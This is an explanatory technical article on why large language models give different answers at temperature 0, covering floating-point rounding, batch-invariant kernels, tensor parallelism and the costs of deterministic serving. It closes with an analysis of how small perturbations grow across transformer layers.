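# Numerical instability and chaos in large language models

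## How computer arithmetic enters a language model's answer

A large language model is a program that continues a text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, adds one token to the end and repeats the process. Chat products usually pick that token partly at random, so the same question can get differently worded answers. A developer can remove this randomness by setting the temperature parameter to 0, which makes the program always take the highest-scoring token. The same prompt should then give the same answer every time, but often it does not. Computers keep a fixed number of digits of each number and round off the rest, and the rounding depends on how the machine organises the calculation. A tiny difference in rounding can change which token scores highest, and since the model computes later scores from the text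 so far, the rest of the answer can change too.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) isolates the effect in a small test. The test ran one fixed prompt through Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, at temperature 0, and varied only the batch in which the prompt was processed. The prompt ran alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 identical copies, and among 128 mixed prompts. In the batch of 8, the answer first differed from the run-alone answer at token 58. The other three batches reproduced the run-alone answer exactly, so the disturbance did not simply grow with batch size. Because the test used only one prompt, it shows that batching can change an answer but not how often it does.

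Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warned in its 2025 API reference that even at temperature 0.0 "the results will not be fully deterministic". According to Anthropic's 2026 release notes, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 accept only the default temperature, so developers can no longer set it to 0. Yet much engineering depends on greedy output being repeatable. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists benchmark evaluations, regression tests, models that grade other models' answers, and distillation, the training of one model on another's output.

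### Floating-point numbers and the order of addition

Floating-point numbers are scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains them using three decimal digits. The numbers 1230 and 23.4 can be stored exactly, as 1.23 × 10³ and 2.34 × 10¹. Their sum, 1253.4, needs five digits, so the machine stores 1.25 × 10³, dropping the remaining 3.4.

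Hardware does the same in binary. It stores a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a fraction that holds the digits. The number of fraction bits determines the spacing, the gap between one storable number and the next (also called the ULP, for "unit in the last place"). Rounding to the nearest storable number causes an error of at most half the spacing.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Spacing between 1 and 2 | Largest rounding error there |
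|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 | 0.0039 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.00049 |
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| FP64 | 11 | 52 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Models commonly run in a 16-bit format, such as FP16 or BF16, which takes half the memory of FP32. BF16 covers about the same range of magnitudes as FP32, but as a result its rounding is eight times as coarse as FP16's.

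The spacing between the numbers a format can store doubles at every power of two. In BF16 it is 1/128 between 1 and 2, 1/8 between 16 and 32, and 2 between 256 and 512, so BF16 cannot store 257. Whether a small number changes a sum therefore depends on the size of the number the program adds it to.

Rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1.0 then gives 1.0043. The nearest values BF16 can store are 1.0 and 1.0078, and 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078 because it is slightly past their midpoint of 1.0039. If 1.0 and 0.0016 are added first, their sum of 1.0016 rounds down to 1.0. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.0.

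Floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c). Swapping two numbers doesn't change their sum, but with three or more, the order of addition can change the total. In FP32 both orders of the example give the same result, but extra precision only moves the rounding error to a later digit. Yuan and colleagues also add 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in two orders, and even the FP32 totals differ in the last bit. Thinking Machines took 1, 0.01, 0.00001 and 0.0000000001 together with their negatives, shuffled the eight numbers ten thousand times and added them in FP64 after each shuffle. This produced 102 different totals, although the exact total is zero.

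Graphics processors, the chips on which most models run, routinely regroup sums. They add a long list quickly by splitting it into pieces, summing the pieces in parallel and combining the subtotals, so a different split produces a different grouping. The kernels (small programs, each for one operation) that multiply BF16 matrices usually reduce the effect of grouping by keeping the running total in FP32 and rounding to BF16 at the end. Two groupings then mostly give the same result, but their results can differ by a full BF16 step when the total is very close to the midpoint between two BF16 numbers.

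### One token's way through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of similar layers. One example is TinyLlama-1.1B, a small open model with 22 layers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) used it for most of their measurements in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*.

The program first looks up the token's embedding, a vector of 2,048 numbers learned in training. The look-up involves no addition, so no variation can start here. The vector becomes the initial hidden state, the representation of this position in the text that each layer then revises in turn.

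Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, and a normalization step before each block scales the hidden state to a standard size. The usual version, RMSNorm, squares the 2,048 entries, averages the squares, divides every entry by the square root of that average and rescales it with a learned weight. Computing the average means adding 2,048 terms, and this is the first step where the way the additions are grouped can affect the result.

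Attention brings in information from earlier in the text. Matrix multiplications turn the normalized state into a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The program takes the dot product of the query with the key of every position so far, converts these scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to compute a weighted average of the values. Another matrix multiplication then mixes the entries of this average. Each dot product is a sum over the entries of a vector. The weighted average and the total used to scale the weights are sums over positions, so they gain terms as the text gets longer.

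The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It consists of two or three matrix multiplications, with a simple function in between that acts on each number separately. Each entry in the product of a matrix and a vector is a sum, which in this model has at least 2,048 terms.

Each block adds its output to the hidden state, h_new = h + F(h), through what is called a residual connection. Each entry's addition involves only two numbers, so their order can't affect the result, but the result still needs rounding. Du and colleagues found that the added part was about 5% of the size of the hidden state, averaged over TinyLlama's layers. If the program stores the hidden state in BF16, adding 0.05 to an entry of 1.0 should increase it by 6.4 times the gap between adjacent BF16 values, but rounding makes the increase exactly 6 gaps.

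According to Thinking Machines, order can matter in only three operations in this pass: normalization, matrix multiplication and attention. The other operations process each number separately.

After the last layer and a final normalization, the model multiplies the final hidden state h by an output matrix W, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary, to get z = W·h. The entries of z are the logits, the scores of the 32,000 candidates for the next token, and each is again a sum of 2,048 products. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) divides the model here into a function f that turns the input into the final hidden state, the matrix W, and the conversion of logits into probabilities. Because the output of f is a list of continuous numbers, researchers can measure how far those numbers move whether or not any word changes.

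### Choosing a token and comparing two answers

The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. A token's probability is e raised to its logit, divided by the sum of e raised to each token's logit. Before applying softmax, the program divides the logits by a number called the temperature. A low temperature increases the differences between logits and concentrates the probability on the token with the highest one. Division by zero is impossible, so at temperature 0 programs skip random sampling and choose the token with the highest logit, a method called greedy decoding.

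The chosen token then becomes the next input. Only its identity is passed back to the first layer, so the input is the same whether the token won narrowly or easily. Rounding errors from earlier steps persist in the KV cache, where programs store the keys and values of earlier positions to avoid recomputing them, and attention reads the cache at every later step. Two runs can therefore produce the same text for a long time while their internal values differ slightly.

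A rounding error can more easily change which token is chosen when the top-two margin, the highest logit minus the second highest, is small. A step with a very small margin is a near-tie. Yuan and colleagues report an example from two BF16 runs on the same question under different set-ups. After identical text, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, and 46.64% and 46.65% in the other.

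The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference of their logits, so these percentages imply a margin of 0.125 between "know" and "have" in one run and practically zero in the other. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, and the probabilities printed for the next three candidates also fit logits on a grid of 0.125. Relative to those three, the logit of "have" was the same in both runs, while the logit of "know" fell by one step. The cause may lie anywhere earlier in the computation, but the smallest change that BF16 can express in this range was enough to swap the words.

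Once two runs have chosen different tokens, they continue from different texts. The divergence step is the first position at which their token sequences differ, which was 58 in the Qwen3-8B test. The exact agreement rate is the share of prompts for which two set-ups produce identical sequences. Du and colleagues use both measures to compare pairs of set-ups. Yuan and colleagues use a measure similar to the divergence step, the first position at which any of twelve set-ups differs from the others. Twelve runs have more chances to diverge early than two, so figures from the two papers are not directly comparable.

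Exact agreement is also a strict test. An answer that differs by a single word, such as "that" in place of "the", counts as a complete failure, whether or not the meaning has changed.

### Four questions that are easy to run together

"Unstable", "nondeterministic" and "chaotic" describe different properties of a language model, though people use the words almost interchangeably. Evidence about one property may not be relevant to the others.

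Comparing bits shows whether a computation varies, provided one states what stays fixed. Du and colleagues ran a system that was deterministic in both BF16 and FP16 but gave different answers in the two formats, so its answers were reproducible only if the format stayed fixed. The setting matters just as much for the next measurement, because a user of a shared server can hold the prompt fixed but cannot control the other requests in the batch.

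A condition number measures how strongly the model, treated as a function f, magnifies a variation. Islam and colleagues push the input x a small distance ε in a chosen direction v and divide the resulting movement of the final hidden state by ε, which gives ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε. A result of 1,000 means that the final hidden state moved a thousand times as far as the input. Because they introduce the change on purpose, the magnification can be enormous even if the program is perfectly repeatable.

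Whether a numerical disturbance changes the text depends as much on the margin between the top two tokens as on the size of the disturbance. Yuan and colleagues found that, before their twelve set-ups diverged, they produced the same token at every position with slightly different probabilities, so the computation varied without changing the text. When the top two tokens are nearly tied, the disturbance doesn't need to be greatly magnified, because a change of one floating-point step in one logit is enough to change which token is chosen.

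Chaos in the strict sense requires a deterministic process that is applied repeatedly, stays within bounds, never settles into a cycle, and drives nearby states apart at an exponential rate. The average rate is called the Lyapunov exponent, and it is positive when nearby states separate. Islam and colleagues use the word "chaotic" for a range of input changes in which rounding errors dominate the movement of the output. This finding concerns magnification within a single pass through the layers, so it doesn't settle whether the process that produces an answer is chaotic in the strict sense. Getting two different answers to one prompt doesn't settle it either, because a chaotic process that starts twice from exactly the same state, under exactly the same arithmetic, follows the same path both times.

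## Why the same request is computed differently

Two runs of the same prompt, even at the same temperature, can differ in the other requests on the server, the number of chips sharing the work and the version of each kernel. Each of these differences can change the order in which the program adds numbers.

### Four kinds of invariance

Run-to-run determinism, which means that the same program returns the same bits every time it is given the same inputs on the same machine, is the easiest property to achieve. Thinking Machines checked this on a graphics processor (GPU) by multiplying two random 2,048-by-2,048 BF16 matrices and repeating the multiplication a thousand times. Every product matched the first exactly.

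Servers process many requests together as a batch, which uses a GPU far more efficiently than handling them one by one. A computation is batch-invariant if a request's result does not depend on how many or which other requests share its batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states this as a condition on a kernel F. Let F_n(X)_i be the output for slot i of a batch X with n requests. If the same request is in slot i of X and slot j of another batch X′ with m requests, then F_n(X)_i = F_m(X′)_j for all n, m, i and j.

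A matrix multiplication can be run-to-run deterministic and still fail this condition. Thinking Machines multiplied a row of 4,096 numbers by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, once alone and once as the first of 2,048 rows. Each version gives the same result every time the script runs, but the two results differed by up to 1,669. The gap looks large because the test used large numbers that nearly cancel. When the products are added in order, the running total reaches about a billion, where neighbouring FP32 numbers are 64 apart.

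Many kernels that are not batch-invariant satisfy a weaker condition, which Zhao and colleagues call position invariance: F_n(PX) = P·F_n(X) for every reordering P of the batch. At a fixed batch size, a request gets the same result in any slot.

A model's output can depend on both the number and the type of GPUs it runs on. Operators often split each matrix of a large model across several GPUs, which is called tensor parallelism. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, ran models with batch-invariant kernels on one GPU and on two. Changing the batch size did not change the text on either set-up, but the two set-ups produced different text. The type of GPU can matter because different chips multiply matrices with different built-in instructions.

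NVIDIA, which makes most of these chips, has a software library that lets programmers choose how repeatable a sum should be. They can choose no guarantee, identical results on repeated runs on the same GPU, or identical results across different GPUs. The last option takes 20% to 30% longer for large sums on an H200, a data-centre GPU. It applies to individual sums, so it does not by itself make a whole model's output identical across GPUs.

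Even a sum that is identical on every GPU changes if the program first rounds its inputs to another number format. No order of addition can ensure that BF16 and FP16 give the same result. In practice, engineers fix the format and don't promise the same result in others. Zhao and colleagues promise the same output whatever else is in the batch, but only if the model weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of work among GPUs stay the same.

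### The dispute over the cause

The common explanation for varying answers is that a GPU runs thousands of threads at once and adds their results in the unpredictable order in which they finish. This can happen when, for example, 100 cores sum one number each using an atomic add, in which each core adds its number to a shared total as soon as it is ready. The hardware guarantees that every number is added, but not the order, so the same program with the same inputs can return different totals.

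Thinking Machines replied in September 2025 that the forward pass of a language model, which turns a text into scores for the next token, normally contains no atomic adds. Usually there are enough rows for each core to sum a whole row. When there are too few rows, a kernel can split each row and add the subtotals in a fixed order, with little loss of speed. The backward pass of attention is the only common operation in language models that is much slower without atomic adds, and only training uses it.

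On this account, the server is deterministic, but its input is the whole batch, including other people's requests. The batch size changes with traffic, and the kernels sum numbers in a different order at different batch sizes. The company says the same thing happens on servers that use CPUs instead of GPUs.

In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of traffic by sending the 1,319 school mathematics problems of the GSM8K benchmark to SGLang, a widely used open-source serving program. They used greedy decoding and sent the problems 8 at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, changing the load changed the text of 790 answers and the final result of 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, it changed 484 texts and 16 results. When they switched on SGLang's deterministic mode, which uses batch-invariant kernels, no text changed.

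That comparison cannot fully separate the two explanations, because new kernels would also remove any atomic adds in the old ones. In the more informative CoRun experiment, Zhao and colleagues kept the standard kernels for matrix multiplication and normalization but changed the scheduling so that the batch always had the same shape. They ran 32 prompts on each of three large models, first individually and then in a batch of 32, and the tokens and their log probabilities matched exactly. If threads in the standard kernels had been adding in random order, a constant shape would not have made the results match. The test generated at most eight tokens per prompt, but comparing exact probabilities can reveal a rounding difference long before it changes a word.

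Thinking Machines is right about the usual kernels, but there are exceptions, so operators still have to check the kernels they use. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) describes a model on NVIDIA's GH200 chip that was not even run-to-run deterministic. A second run in the same process reproduced the bits at only 30% of positions, and the deterministic setting in PyTorch, the software framework, did not fix it. The cause was an attention kernel in NVIDIA's cuDNN library. With that kernel disabled, all positions matched and generation was no slower. *Batch Invariance*, part of the documentation for vLLM, the other leading open-source serving program, describes another exception. By default, vLLM uses atomic adds in one step for models with LoRA adapters, which are small add-on matrices that customise a model.

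### How batch size changes the order of addition

The PCIe version of NVIDIA's H100 GPU has 114 cores. A large batch provides enough work for all of them, but a small batch would leave some idle. Programmers therefore write kernels that divide the work of a small batch more finely, which changes how the sums are grouped.

Normalization uses the average of the squared entries in each token's hidden state, which is stored as a row. With enough tokens in the batch, each core takes a whole row and adds it up from start to finish. Going from 200 rows to 2,000 doesn't change the order of addition within a row, because each core just handles more rows in turn. With only a few rows, a fast kernel splits each row among several cores and combines the subtotals, so the numbers are added in a different order.

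Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a row of four numbers. In a batch of one, two cores compute (a + b) + (c + d). In a batch of four, one core computes ((a + b) + c) + d. Adding a zero to the earlier BF16 example gives the row 1.0, 0, 0.0016 and 0.0027, which sums to 1.0078 in the batch of one and 1.0 in the batch of four. Keeping the running total in FP32 makes such a visible difference rare.

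A batch-invariant kernel uses the same grouping for every batch size. The simplest way to do this is to assign each row to one core, which leaves some cores idle when the batch is small. Thinking Machines considers this tolerable because a small batch doesn't take long.

In matrix multiplication, a kernel cuts the output into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to one core, which computes every dot product in it from beginning to end. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers in tiles of 128 by 128 makes 64 tiles, so 50 of the H100's 114 cores would have no work. A split-K kernel gives those cores work by dividing each dot product along the dimension called K. For a dot product of 4,096 terms, one core might add the first 2,048 and another the rest, and a final step then adds the two subtotals.

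Besides splitting, the choice of GPU instruction can also change the result of this operation. GPUs have special instructions that multiply small blocks of numbers at once, and instructions for different block sizes can add in different orders internally. An instruction built for 256 rows wastes most of its computation on a batch of 32, so fast software switches to one for smaller blocks. Thinking Machines' batch-invariant version uses one tile size and one instruction for every batch, and never splits K.

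**Attention.** Attention also sums over positions in the text, and a server may split the same text into different pieces. It processes the prompt whole or in chunks (prefill), then generates one token at a time (decoding). It may also reuse keys and values stored for an earlier request with the same opening.

Suppose a kernel processes keys in blocks of 32, with 80 positions already in the cache and 48 new ones. If the kernel handles the cached and new keys separately, it needs three blocks for the cached keys and two for the new ones, and the last block of each group is only half full. If the server had processed all 128 positions together, the kernel would have needed only four full blocks, with different boundaries. Thinking Machines avoids this difference by writing the new keys and values into the cache before attention starts, so that the kernel always reads one continuous list.

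Decoding is more difficult because each request contributes only one query per step. With few requests, a handful of cores would process thousands of keys while the others sat idle. Split-KV kernels avoid this by dividing the keys and values among several cores and combining the partial results. They normally use enough equal splits to keep the GPU busy, so 1,000 keys in four splits means 250 each. The number of splits depends on what else the GPU is doing, so the grouping depends on the batch.

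A server that always uses four splits can still group the same sum differently. When it generates a token at position 1,000, the boundaries fall at 250, 500 and 750, so the sum consists of four groups of 250. When it processes that position within a 2,000-token prompt, the boundaries fall at 500, 1,000 and 1,500, so the sum for position 1,000 consists of two groups of 500.

The solution is to fix the size of each split and let the number of splits vary. With 256 keys per split, 1,000 keys make three full splits and one of 232. The boundaries stay at 256, 512 and 768 no matter how much of the text the server processes at once.

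The scheduler also has to cut prompts at these boundaries. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, a 2025 article from the organisation behind SGLang, gives the example of two 6,000-token prompts, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per chunk and a split size of 2,048. Ordinary scheduling puts the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second in the first chunk, which cuts the second prompt 144 tokens into its second split. If the first prompt were shorter, the second would be cut at a different point. In deterministic mode, SGLang cuts prompts only at multiples of 2,048 tokens.

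### A thousand answers to one prompt

Thinking Machines tested how much of this variation reaches the text by asking Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to answer the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 answers can account for at most 8 of the 80 distinct texts, so at least 72 came from the other 992 answers, which diverged later.

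With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same. The test used only one prompt, so it doesn't establish how many different answers to expect in general, but it does show that only the kernels needed fixing on this server.

The speed test used a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on one GPU. With its default settings, vLLM took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced that to 42 seconds. Thinking Machines had not put much effort into optimising the kernels.

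Later that month LMSYS built SGLang's deterministic mode on the same kernels. In one test, LMSYS ran prompts of different lengths, taken from the same long text, in random batches 50 times. Ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs for a prompt, while deterministic mode always produced one. The average slowdown was 34%, compared with 62% for Thinking Machines, whose run time rose from 26 seconds to 42.

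SGLang's mode also covers random sampling. Ordinary sampling is not repeatable when the batch changes, even if the seed (the number that starts a random sequence) is fixed. SGLang computes random-looking noise from each request's own seed, adds it to the logits and picks the token with the highest result, so the same logits and seed always give the same token. In November 2026, Xin and colleagues found that sampled answers still changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens. The answers stayed the same when every request used plain temperature sampling.

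### The cost, and ways to reduce it

Published slowdowns from deterministic inference range from about a third to a factor of ten. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42* that a single deterministic request can slow down all the others in its batch. Ten ordinary requests in SGLang produced 845 tokens per second in total, and adding an eleventh raised this to 931. If the eleventh needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use slower kernels, and the total fell to 415.

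| Measured by | Workload | Time relative to ordinary mode |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | 1,000 short answers, vLLM | 1.6 times |
| LMSYS | 256 requests, SGLang | 1.34 times on average |
| Gond and colleagues | 11 simultaneous requests, SGLang | 2.2 times |
| Zhao and colleagues | One decoding step for 32 requests | 4.6 times |
| Xin and colleagues | Two larger models on four GPUs, SGLang and vLLM | 1.67 to 10.3 times |

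Part of this spread comes from the workload. Xin and colleagues included overloaded servers, where slower processing also makes requests wait in a queue. The shape of the matrices matters too. Thinking Machines reported that its matrix multiplication was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library, but when Gond and colleagues ran the same kernel on a matrix from Llama-3.1-8B, it was 63% slower. Software also improves quickly. SGLang's deterministic mode ran 1.76 times as fast in the 2026 version that Xin and colleagues used as in the older version that LLM-42 was built on.

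LLM-42 avoids most of the slowdown by running the fast kernels and correcting their output afterwards. It resembles speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them together. LLM-42 uses the same model for both steps, so a drafted token can fail the check only because of rounding.

Suppose the system checks four tokens at a time. It processes the prompt separately from other requests, which gives a reliable first token, and then drafts three more with the fast kernels. It then runs all four through the model again in a single pass. This pass always contains the same number of tokens, so the standard kernels add in the same order every time. If all three drafted tokens match the check, the system keeps them, along with the extra token the check produces. If only the first drafted token matches, the system keeps it, replaces the second with the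 checked version and discards the third.

The system also replaces the drafted keys and values in the cache with those computed during the check, so rounding differences from the draft cannot change later tokens. Every check produces at least one new token, so generation always makes progress.

Longer windows reduce the computation needed to check each token but waste more work when a mismatch occurs. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, the system had to recompute 6.8% of tokens with windows of 32 and 46% with windows of 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check short windows from several requests in one pass. In the eleven-request example, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second instead of 415. But in the prototype, each check briefly pauses every request, and requests cannot share a stored prompt opening.

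In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) reduce the checking further by running it only when the top two logits are close. For Llama-3.1-8B, checking 18.6% of the steps was enough to make every test answer repeatable. But they chose the threshold for "close" by trying values until no test answer varied, so a rare large disturbance could still go undetected. LLM-42 checks every token, so it needs no such threshold.

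CoRun prevents differences instead of correcting them. It processes each prompt by itself, then pads every decoding batch with dummy tokens to a constant size, 256 in the experiments. It also turns off split-KV during decoding, because the lengths of the other requests can change the splits even when the batch size is constant. CoRun processed 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The padding wastes computation when traffic is light. With one active request and more than 64 slots, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode.

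Xin and colleagues observe in Detent that many fast kernels are batch-invariant once their settings are fixed, and that results vary because the serving software chooses a kernel and its settings to suit the batch. Their program finds the few values through which the batch affects this choice and replaces them with constants tuned to the expected traffic. Each output token then took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as in ordinary mode. Much of this speed can be lost if the traffic changes and the constants are not retuned. In the worst case, settings tuned for short chats took 4.17 times as long on long documents as settings tuned for those documents.

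### Changing the number of GPUs

None of these methods ensures the same answer when the number of GPUs changes. Under tensor parallelism, some multiplications split each long dot product among the GPUs. Each GPU adds its own share, and an all-reduce step adds the subtotals. For a dot product with 4,096 products, one GPU adds them all in a single sequence, while four GPUs each add 1,024 and then combine the subtotals. The grouping therefore depends on the number of GPUs, even if every kernel is batch-invariant.

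Zhang and colleagues measured this by generating answers to competition mathematics problems with fixed seeds under twelve combinations of GPU count (1, 2, 4 or 8) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). With ordinary kernels, Qwen3-8B produced twelve different texts for every problem in one of the two problem sets, compared with an average of 7.87 per problem with batch-invariant kernels.

That figure is close to the number expected from how the GPUs' subtotals are added. One GPU has no subtotals from other GPUs to combine, and with two GPUs the order of the two subtotals doesn't matter, so each of these set-ups gives the same text at all three batch sizes. With four or eight GPUs, the order could vary with the batch size, so each set-up can give up to three texts. The maximum is 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8.

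To get the same text on every set-up, Zhang and colleagues arrange all the additions in one fixed binary tree. With eight blocks of products, the tree adds neighbouring blocks in pairs, then adds the four sums in pairs, then adds the last two sums. One GPU can compute the whole tree, two GPUs can each compute half and combine the results at the top, and four GPUs can each start with one pair. The grouping is the same in every case, and all twelve set-ups tested produced identical texts and probabilities. Together with batch-invariant kernels, the method took 22% to 63% longer than ordinary BF16 on four GPUs.

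Serving software has since solved part of the problem. At launch, SGLang's deterministic mode worked only with one or two GPUs. By November 2026, the deterministic modes in both SGLang and vLLM passed all of Xin and colleagues' batch tests on four GPUs. With these modes, answers on a given four-GPU server don't depend on the batch, but an eight-GPU server may still give different answers from a four-GPU one.

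### What operators and customers can get in late 2026

Batch invariance is now an option in the main open-source serving programs, though not the default. In late November 2026, vLLM still described its version as beta. Its documentation once listed only NVIDIA's H and B series of GPUs as supported, but now also lists somewhat older NVIDIA chips and some from AMD and Intel. The tested models include DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open models. When a model is split over several GPUs, the software can still switch methods with the batch size if the size of the data the GPUs exchange is not a multiple of 16 bytes, but this does not affect any of the tested models.

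SGLang has also expanded its deterministic mode, which at launch handled only dense models (those that use all their weights for every token). Its current documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, includes an example with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. With one of the three main attention options, the mode still cannot reuse stored computations for the start of a prompt.

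Some developers build batch invariance into a model's software from the start. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes batch-invariant kernels that make results in training and serving agree bit for bit. DeepSeek gave up split-K and wrote two attention kernels, used in different situations, that add numbers in the same order. The company describes the overhead of batch-invariant decoding as negligible.

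Customers of a hosted model have much less control. Many services accept a seed, but it fixes only the random draws, and a different batch can still change the probabilities used in those draws. Hydari and Iqbal conclude in *The Token Not Taken* (2026) that a seed usually cannot remove batch and numerical effects in a managed service, though people who run their own server can control some of them. Gond and colleagues propose a setting that would let customers request determinism for individual calls, so that only those calls would need checking.

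## How a small difference grows or shrinks across the layers

A different batch or number of GPUs changes the last digits of a few numbers early in the computation. The remaining layers can magnify that difference a hundredfold or almost erase it before the model computes its logits. The outcome depends on the text and on the direction of the change.

### Worst-case, average and directional magnification

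The Jacobian J of a function f is the matrix of its derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. For a small perturbation δ to the input x, f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ. Even a nonlinear layer therefore multiplies a small enough difference by approximately J. Because J depends on x, researchers have to compute it again for every text.

J stretches some directions more than others. The worst-case condition number is its largest singular value, σ₁, which is the largest factor by which J can stretch any perturbation. The directional condition number, ‖Jv‖, is the stretch along a chosen unit vector v. The root-mean-square average of the stretch over random directions equals the root mean square of all n singular values.

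Suppose a function of two numbers has a Jacobian that makes a perturbation along the first axis 64 times longer and leaves one along the second axis unchanged. A perturbation of length 1 that points almost along the second axis might have a component of only 1/64 along the first. The Jacobian increases that component to 1, so the perturbation now has a component of about 1 on each axis and its length grows to about √2, or 1.41.

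Few directions in a plane lie that close to the second axis. At 45 degrees, the perturbation still grows by a factor of 45. But a hidden state has thousands of entries, and in 4,096 dimensions a random vector of length 1 has a component of typical size 1/64 on each axis. If J multiplies one axis by 64 and leaves the other 4,095 alone, a perturbation can grow by a factor of up to 64, but a random one typically grows by a factor of only 1.41.

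The singular values of a real model are spread much more widely. For the prompt "The capital of France is", Islam and colleagues found that the two largest were 615 and 387, while the smallest of the 4,096 was about 3 × 10⁻⁹. To first order, moving the input by a millionth along the top direction moves the final hidden state by 0.0006, and the same step along the bottom direction moves it by 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. Islam and colleagues measure directional condition numbers because a worst-case estimate is often too pessimistic in so many dimensions.

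All these measures are absolute, whereas rounding errors grow with the numbers they affect. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, therefore use relative condition numbers, such as ‖J‖·‖x‖/‖f(x)‖, where ‖J‖ is the largest singular value of J. Suppose x has length 10, f(x) has length 1,000, and ‖J‖ is 100, so a small perturbation can grow up to a hundredfold. The relative condition number is 1 because the vector's length also grows a hundredfold, so the perturbation does not grow relative to the vector.

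### Inherited error and new error

Each operation receives numbers that earlier rounding has already shifted, and then rounds its own result. Wong, Sun and Sinha (2026), in *Induced Numerical Instability*, give a bound that separates the two effects. Let ε be the largest relative rounding error of the number format, which is 2⁻¹¹ for FP16 and 2⁻²⁴ for FP32, and let L be the largest stretch anywhere near x. If ŷ is the computed result, then

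‖ŷ − f(x)‖ ≤ L·ε·‖x‖ + ε·‖f(x)‖ + O(ε²).

The term L·ε·‖x‖ is the rounding error of the input after the function has magnified it, and ε·‖f(x)‖ is the error from rounding the result. The remainder, O(ε²), is negligible. With L = 10, ‖x‖ = 1 and ‖f(x)‖ = 2 in FP16, the magnified input error is up to 0.0049 and the error from rounding the result is up to 0.00098.

Each layer passes its error on to the next, which adds a new error of its own. Suppose each new error is at most r. If every layer can double the existing error, the bound on the total grows from r to 3r, 7r and 15r over the first four layers, and exceeds a billion r after 30. If every layer halves the existing error, the total never reaches 2r. Actual errors are usually far below such bounds, which are calculated as if every error pointed in the worst direction.

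The bound of Wong and colleagues accounts for rounding only in the input and output of f, so a long sum inside f needs its own analysis. Budzinskiy and colleagues use the standard result that adding d numbers one after another gives an error of at most about (d − 1)·ε times the sum of their absolute values. For 4,096 numbers, (d − 1)·ε is 0.00024 in FP32. In BF16 it is about 16, and the result holds only when (d − 1)·ε is below 1, so it gives no guarantee. Kernels usually avoid this problem by keeping the running total in FP32.

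Budzinskiy and colleagues also derive a worst-case error bound for a whole transformer, which depends on the size of the weights and on how fast the hidden state grows from layer to layer. Smaller weights do not necessarily make a model more accurate. Shrinking the matrices that project each block's output into the hidden state leaves the relative error unchanged if the hidden state shrinks in proportion. Their experiments with GPT-2 confirmed this.

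### What each part of a layer does to a perturbation

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) computed Jacobians separately for the parts of a trained transformer. They mainly used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 28 layers and hidden states of 1,536 numbers. They repeated the measurements on Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, and found the same overall pattern.

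**Feed-forward block.** This block multiplies two transformed copies of its input:

MLP(x) = W_down( SiLU(W_gate·x) ⊙ W_up·x ).

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU(t) = t/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is a smooth function that is close to t for large positive t and close to 0 for very negative t. The product rule gives the Jacobian

J = W_down·[ diag(s)·W_up + diag(d)·W_gate ],

with s = SiLU(W_gate·x) and d = W_up·x ⊙ SiLU′(W_gate·x). Since s and d depend on the input, the same weights can shrink one perturbation and magnify another. If every vector has only one entry and all three weights are 1, the block computes x·SiLU(x). Its derivative is 0.23 at x = 0.2 and 3.9 at x = 2.

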